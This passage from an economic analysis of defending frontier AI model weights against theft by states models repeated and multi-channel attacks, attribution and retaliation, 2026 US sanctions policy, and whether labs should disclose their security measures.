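| Nobody learns, but the defence may be strong or weak | 15% | 14% | 13% | 36% |

The last row assumes that the defence is equally likely to be strong, with each campaign succeeding 5% of the time, or weak, with each succeeding 25% of the time. Every failed campaign makes it a little more likely that the defence is strong.

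The state probably learns more from repeated attempts than the company does, because the state always knows when it has failed, while the company learns from an attempt only if it notices the attempt.

How much a defender should rely on learning from attacks depends on how much it loses in each one. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled a defender who faces 25 possible kinds of attack and is unsure which is cheapest for the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest one still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has to buy all its protection at the start buys 12 defences and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. One who can add more later starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a return of 53% on its security spending instead of 31%. With high uncertainty, the first defender buys nothing, while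 the second still starts with seven defences.

So it can be rational to wait and see where the attacks come. But in this model each attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from its losses. A company can treat stolen passwords and infected laptops this way, but not the last barrier around the weights, because the first successful attack there would be the theft of the weights.

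A state can also divide its effort among several attacks. Levitin and Hausken (2010), in *Resource Distribution in Multiple Attacks Against a Single Target*, examine whether an attacker with limited resources should make one large attack or several smaller ones, stopping when one succeeds, and how the answer depends on the intensity of the contest, which is the exponent m. Suppose a state would have a 50% chance of success if it spent all its money on one attack, and the defence stays equally strong throughout. If m = 1, splitting the money equally between two attacks raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 56%, and the state saves half the money if the first one works. If m = 2, splitting it lowers the chance to 36%, because each smaller attack has only a 20% chance of success.

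Repeated attacks make partial protection less worthwhile. In the simple contest, a company keeps its weights through one campaign with probability √(d/V). If the same defence faces three independent campaigns, and the state treats each as if it were the last, that probability falls to (d/V)^1.5. A defence equal to a quarter of V protects the weights half the time against one campaign, but one time in eight against three. The company therefore does best either to pay for full deterrence or to add nothing. With β = 5 and L = $8 billion, deterrence is the best choice until V reaches $40 billion, compared with $20 billion for a single campaign. The cost of deterrence doesn't change, because a state that doesn't find the first campaign worth attempting has no reason to begin a series.

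### Many ways in

*Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) models a conflict between nations in which the attacker can choose among many channels of attack. The paper assumes that both sides choose their spending at the same time, because states keep their cyber capabilities secret. Whoever spends more on a channel wins it outright, as in a contest with an infinite exponent m. The systems behind the channels are connected, so an attacker who gets through one channel can reach every system.

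The attacker needs only one channel and picks it at random. The defender has to protect every channel, so its potential loss has to justify the cost of protecting them all. Lillethun and Sharma therefore divide the defender's value by the number of channels to get its "effective value", and the side with the higher effective value has the advantage. If success is worth $2 billion to the attacker and would cost the defender $10 billion, and a dollar buys both sides the same strength, the attacker has the advantage when there are more than five channels.

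| Channels | Defender's effective value | Chance that the attacker stays away | Chance of a break-in | Defender's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 80% | 10% | $2 billion |
| 4 | $2.5 billion | 20% | 40% | $8 billion |
| 10 | $1 billion | 0 | 75% | $10 billion |

With ten channels, the defender is the weaker side even though it has five times as much at stake, and half the time it does best not to defend at all. The effect is smaller than the model predicts if some channels are much harder to use than others, or if one measure protects several of them. But the result is still another reason to remove channels before spending more on guarding them.

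In the model, better technology that makes defence cheaper leaves the attacker less likely to invest if the defender has the higher effective value. If the attacker's value is higher, cheaper defence narrows the gap and, oddly, both sides spend more.

### The patient intruder

In an extension of the model, an attacker who has broken in decides how many of the connected systems to exploit. Each exploited system yields something immediately, such as the data already on it, and more later if the attacker stays hidden. But each carries a risk of discovery, and a defender who finds the attacker in one system removes them from every system. The attacker can mount what Lillethun and Sharma call a major attack, exploiting every system immediately, or a minor attack, exploiting only a few to try to stay in longer.

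Suppose there are 80 systems, and exploiting each one carries a 10% chance of discovery. Each exploited system gives the attacker $5 million at once and another $100 million later if nobody discovers any of the intrusions. A patient attacker does best by exploiting 11 systems, which gives it a 31% chance of staying hidden and an expected gain of about $400 million. An attacker that exploits all 80 is almost certain to be caught, but its expected gain is about $402 million. An attacker therefore has almost no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

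The attacker's choice may matter a great deal to the defender. If each system causes $1 million in immediate damage and $100 million over the long run, the patient attack costs the defender about $356 million. The major attack costs about $82 million, because it exposes the intruder before most of the damage is done. If the immediate damage is instead $20 million per system, the major attack costs $1.6 billion and the patient attack about $565 million.

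Near the point where the attacker is indifferent, the defender does worse against the patient attacker if long-run losses, relative to immediate ones, matter more to the defender than long-run gains do to the attacker. Lillethun and Sharma add that, once security spending is included, the difference affects the defender only if the defender has the lower effective value. Otherwise, the defender's total cost is almost the same in both cases.

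The study later appeared in *Economic Inquiry*, according to The Debrief's *Fortune Favors the Aggressor*. The article's summary that slow attacks are much more likely to succeed is slightly imprecise, because in the model patience affects how long an attacker stays inside, not whether it gets in.

The case for fearing a patient attacker is much stronger for a company that keeps producing new AI models than for a single finished model, where it is weak because discovering the intruder does not bring back the stolen copy. If each stolen model costs the company $2 billion, a state that steals the current one in a noisy operation and is then shut out causes a $2 billion loss. A state that stays hidden for three years and copies six models in turn causes a $12 billion loss, and during that time the company doesn't know of any failure it could learn from.

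A company can make a patient attack less attractive by searching for intruders already inside. In the example with 80 systems, doubling the chance of discovery to 20% per system more than halves the patient attacker's expected gain. The attacker then switches to the major attack, and the defender's loss falls from about $356 million to about $80 million.

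## Retaliation, detection and disclosure of defences

When the company in that example finds an intruder, the intruder loses only its access. The victim's government could also punish the state behind the operation, which would give that state more to lose from an attack without changing the company's defences.

### What an expected penalty is worth

Let K be the expected penalty for an attack, meaning the chance that a government identifies the attacker and retaliates, times the cost it then imposes. A 25% chance of a $10 billion loss gives K = $2.5 billion. (These figures, and those in the later worked examples, are illustrative.)

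Suppose the state faces K whether or not it gets the weights, and however much it spends. The penalty then has no effect on the best size of an attack, only on whether an attack is worth making. An attack in the simple contest brings a net gain of (√V − √d)², so the state stays out once

(√V − √d)² ≤ K

With V = $10 billion and K = $2.5 billion, the effective defence needed falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion.

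| Expected penalty, K | Defence needed, d | Price of deterrence if β = 5 | Chance of theft just below that defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $2 billion | Near 0 |
| $0.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.62 billion | 10% |
| $0.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.28 billion | 20% |
| $0.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $0.98 billion | 30% |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 50% |

A penalty worth 1% of V reduces the defence needed by 19%, because a state facing a strong defence expects to gain so little that even a small penalty cancels the gain.

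The last column shows the danger of relying on a penalty. If the company cuts its defence to $2.5 billion and the threat of retaliation turns out to be empty, the state spends $2.5 billion and succeeds half the time.

A penalty can also make up for a laboratory's weak incentives. The laboratory described earlier, which stood to lose only $2 billion, spent $0.5 billion on security and lost its weights half the time. With a penalty of K = $2.5 billion, that spending would be enough to deter the state.

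A fixed cost of entry works like a penalty, and the two add up. If a state has to commit $0.9 billion to people and access before it has any chance of success, a penalty of $1.6 billion is enough to bring the total to $2.5 billion.

A penalty is much more effective if it applies to failed attempts as well as thefts. If the state pays $2.5 billion only when it succeeds, the prize is in effect worth $7.5 billion, so the company needs a defence of $7.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion if failed attempts are punished too. The threat also has to cover every route. If the state can attack through a supplier without being traced, and the defence on that route is $4 billion, it will do so and succeed 37% of the time.

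### Who did it?

Punishment deters a state only if the state expects holding back to make punishment less likely. If a state expects a 60% chance of punishment when it attacks and a 35% chance when it doesn't, only the 25-percentage-point difference counts. For a punishment that costs the state $10 billion, K is $2.5 billion rather than $6 billion.

This difference is central to the model of retaliation for cyberattacks in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but suffers a net loss from retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates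 only when it is confident enough that a particular attacker is guilty.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real example of each. Iran failed to detect Stuxnet for more than a year, blaming faulty parts and poor engineering for its broken centrifuges. In 1998 the United States misidentified an attacker. It blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm by blaming Russian hackers for hacking done on behalf of the party's Michigan branch.

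Because the defender has to weigh the suspects against each other, each attacker's behaviour affects the others. If one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the rest less, so the rest also attack more. Wolitzky summarised this to MIT News as "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." Attackers can also imitate the prime suspect, as Russian military intelligence did when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics. A government that blamed China for every attempt on an AI laboratory would make such attempts safer for other attackers.

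### When better detection backfires

One might expect any improvement in detection or attribution to strengthen deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements weaken it.

In their first example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. When Iran next sees an attack that looks Saudi, it is only about 38% sure that Saudi Arabia is responsible and does not retaliate. Saudi Arabia, now safe from retaliation, attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so when Iran sees an attack that looks Israeli, its confidence that Israel is responsible drops from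 76% to about 62%. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

The second example has a single attacker, North Korea, and a defender, the United States, that retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure it was attacked. An alarm goes off in three quarters of attacks, but also in a quarter of cases where there was no attack. North Korea attacks 25% of the time, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of alarms. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code makes them certain, but an alarm without it now seems more likely to be false than before, and the United States retaliates after only a third of those alarms. North Korea responds by attacking 33% of the time. Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is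 usually a mistake.

They prove that four kinds of improvement never weaken deterrence:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender correctly identifies who carried out the additional ones
- missing an attack altogether instead of blaming the wrong party for it
- reducing false alarms
- detecting more attacks of every kind, if this does not affect how well the defender can tell the attackers apart.

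For an AI company, reducing false alarms is probably the most practical step. Researchers move large files all the time, and a government will not retaliate over an alarm that an engineer's backup might have triggered. Strict rules on who may copy the weights would make a real theft easier to distinguish. Forensic watermarks would help less, because they identify the site that leaked the weights, not the thief.

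These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. If the defender improves it secretly, the improvement can only help.

Adding a milder punishment can also weaken deterrence, because a government may be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one whenever it is unsure of the culprit, and attackers will anticipate this. Adding a more destructive option always strengthens deterrence in the model, but the model leaves out wider risks, such as making nuclear threats normal.

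### The record of indictments and sanctions

The United States has often done little even when it knew, or thought it knew, who had attacked it. Baliga and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a government would want to retaliate if it knew the culprit.

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, cites a Reuters report that an American interagency committee approved export restrictions on these companies in 2025. The restrictions would have put them on the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed firm. By June 2026 the administration had not listed them, because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. A Chinese official who saw this would have good reason to use a low value of K.

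Punishment has also been slow and narrow. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. US sanctions followed in October, three and a half years after the copying ended, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They bar Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or bonds in a start-up that Ding had founded, an investment firm and three related funds. Beijing objected strongly, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports, but the sanctions did almost no harm to the Chinese state itself.

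The best evidence that penalties can work comes from the 2010s. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015, under threat of sanctions, China agreed with the United States that neither government would steal trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The security company FireEye saw far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups from mid-2014 onwards.

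That timing fits the indictments better than the agreement. But China was also reorganising its military and pursuing corrupt officials in those years, and some of its hackers may have become harder to notice. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement's wording also suits model weights poorly, since a state that wanted them for its army or intelligence services could argue that it was not seeking a commercial advantage.

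Witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Decades of theft show that past penalties were too small or too unlikely to stop it. The United States has rarely imposed a large and credible penalty, so this record doesn't show that one would fail. Successful deterrence is also hard to see, since an operation that a state decides against leaves no evidence.

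It seems safest to assume that K is small for a state that values the weights highly. Even a small K is useful, but a company should not cut its defences in the hope that K is large.

### Measures against AI theft in 2026

Most of the American proposals in 2026 concerned distillation, not the theft of weights. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, the executive branch would have 180 days to determine who had extracted abilities from American models and would publish a list of those responsible. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026)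 estimates that the act would require $35 million in spending through 2031.

The next day, the White House promised in a memo to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026)). Three agencies published their advisory on distillation in September.

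*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced a joint report that two House committees released on 20 November. The report is mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, but one of its five groups of recommendations, about a page long, is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". That group is based on the finding, in the text published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) counts 12 recommendations in all, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

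American firms' use of Chinese models, the committees' main subject, also affects the credibility of penalties. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on these models. The more such firms there are, the more sanctions would hurt the United States, and the less likely a foreign government is to believe the threat.

Penalising only distillation could also make theft more attractive. In an earlier example, distillation limited V to $1.5 billion. An expected penalty of $1 billion on distillation would raise V to $2.5 billion, and the company would then need another $1 billion of effective defence unless theft carried a penalty too. An expected penalty of $0.13 billion on attempted theft would cancel the increase, so a government that punishes distillation has good reason to punish attempted theft of weights as well.

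Two other American measures probably add little to K, because they apply whether or not a firm has stolen anything. One is an October order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, to which China objected (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The other is a rule of 16 November that blocks Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). If anything, measures like these leave the United States with fewer penalties to threaten. Zhipu, one of the companies the September advisory accuses of distillation, is already on the Entity List, so the threat of listing cannot deter it. The chip rule might even raise V, because although it makes a stolen model harder to run, it also makes a new one harder to train, and training takes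 far more chips.

Sources disagree about how firmly governments should commit to retaliation. Just Security prefers discretionary sanctions, because the president can then offer to withhold them if the distillation stops. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender who can commit in advance to retaliate deters every attacker better than one who decides afterwards, although it should sometimes retaliate less often when the evidence is ambiguous. Discretion makes sense for distillation, which goes on for months and which a company can agree to end. The case for commitment is stronger for weight theft, because once the state has the weights there is little left to bargain over.

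Baliga and colleagues add that a defender should direct its threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who aren't necessarily the most aggressive. With an effective defence of $2.5 billion, a penalty of $0.43 billion deters a state that values the weights at $5 billion. Deterring a state that values them at $60 billion would require a penalty of about $38 billion.

### The case for showing defences

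A defence can deter a state only if the state knows about it. Zhuang and Bier proved more generally that a defender whose investments the attacker can see does at least as well as one who keeps them secret, provided the attacker has a single best response to the defence the secretive defender would choose.

The open defender could always choose that same defence, and the attacker would respond in the same way, so the defender would choose a different one only if it expected to do at least as well.

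The size of this first-mover advantage depends on V. The table applies the result to the simple contest with β = 5 and L = $8 billion. When the defence is secret, the state acts on a correct guess about the company's budget but cannot see any change to it.

| Willingness to pay, V | Secret: budget | Secret: chance of theft | Secret: total cost | Open: budget | Open: chance of theft | Open: total cost |
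|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.28 billion | 20% | $2.88 billion | $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $1.78 billion | 33% | $4.44 billion | $4 billion | 0 | $4 billion |
| $40 billion | $2 billion | 50% | $6 billion | $2 billion | 50% | $6 billion |
| $80 billion | $1.78 billion | 67% | $7.11 billion | $1 billion | 75% | $7 billion |

Openness helps a company most when deterrence is affordable. With V = $10 billion, the secretive company stops spending at $1.28 billion because spending more would make an attack less likely to succeed but would not discourage the state from attacking. At V = $40 billion, openness makes no difference. At $80 billion, the open company gains slightly by spending less, because a smaller visible defence draws a smaller attack.

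Zhuang and Bier expect their results to change little if the two sides know somewhat less about each other's values than the model assumes. The theorem also assumes that a defence is equally strong whether or not the attacker can see it, which is a more serious problem for a company protecting weights.

### The case for secrecy

Disclosing details that help an attacker prepare lowers β. An attacker who knows which sensors a company uses can buy the same ones and practise against them. One who knows the building plans, the suppliers and the names of the people with access can skip months of reconnaissance.

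In the first row of the table, openness saves the company $0.88 billion if β stays at 5. If disclosure lowers β to about 3.5, deterrence costs $2.88 billion and the saving disappears. So openness is the better policy in this case as long as it reduces the defence's effectiveness by less than about 31%. Disclosing a full set of plans could easily reduce it by more than that, while disclosing only that the weights sit on an isolated network would reduce it by much less. Defences that depend on surprise, such as decoy files and hidden sensors, lose the most from disclosure.

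The other difficulty is that a state may not believe what a company announces. A weakly defended company has reason to claim that it is strong, so the state learns little from an unsupported claim. Suppose V = $10 billion and a company has paid $2 billion for an effective defence of $10 billion, but the state thinks the effective defence is only $4 billion. The state spends about $2.3 billion on an attack that has a 19% chance of stealing the weights. This is about $0.4 billion more than it can expect to gain, so both sides would have been better off if the state had known how strong the defence was.

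Claims that an attacker cannot check can still be useful to a defender. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, analyse a game in which a defender can signal its ability to retaliate but cannot identify an attacker with certainty. In some equilibria, the signals deter the attacker and leave the defender better off. These signals concern retaliation, however, and a state can test a company's defences more easily than it can test a government's resolve.

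### Proof without detail

Deterrence depends on how strong a defence is, so a company could try to prove that its defences are strong without revealing how they work, which is where secrecy matters most.

An independent inspector could certify that a site meets a published standard. The draft SL5 standard is already public, so a state can read what compliance would involve, but it would not learn from the certificate which products the company had bought or where the sensors were. The inspector's full report would be worth stealing, so it would also need protection. A single overall rating is safer than separate ratings for staff, networks and suppliers, because separate ratings would show an attacker the weakest route. The state would have to trust the inspector, so an inspector chosen and paid by the company would be less convincing than one that answered to a government.

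Some defences are convincing because they are expensive and hard to fake. A foreign government can see that a company has built a guarded site, closed its other sites or stopped letting researchers work from home, and can conclude that the company is serious without knowing what is inside the building.

If companies with strong defences could prove it, observers would start to assume that companies that stayed silent had weak ones. That would put pressure on the silent companies to improve, but it would also help states choose which company to attack. The press reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings may already have had this effect. A company whose defences are still weak has good reason to improve them before it submits to a public rating.

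Attack tests could provide the most direct proof, if the testers published only what they had spent and whether they had reached the weights. Suppose ten independent tests, each costing $50 million, all fail. In the simple contest, the chance of this is only about 0.1% if d is $50 million, so the tests would rule out a defence that weak. But the chance is 39% if d is $500 million and 82% if d is $2.5 billion, so a state could not be confident which of these two it faced. With K = $2.5 billion, the stronger defence would deter a state with V = $10 billion, but the weaker one would not.
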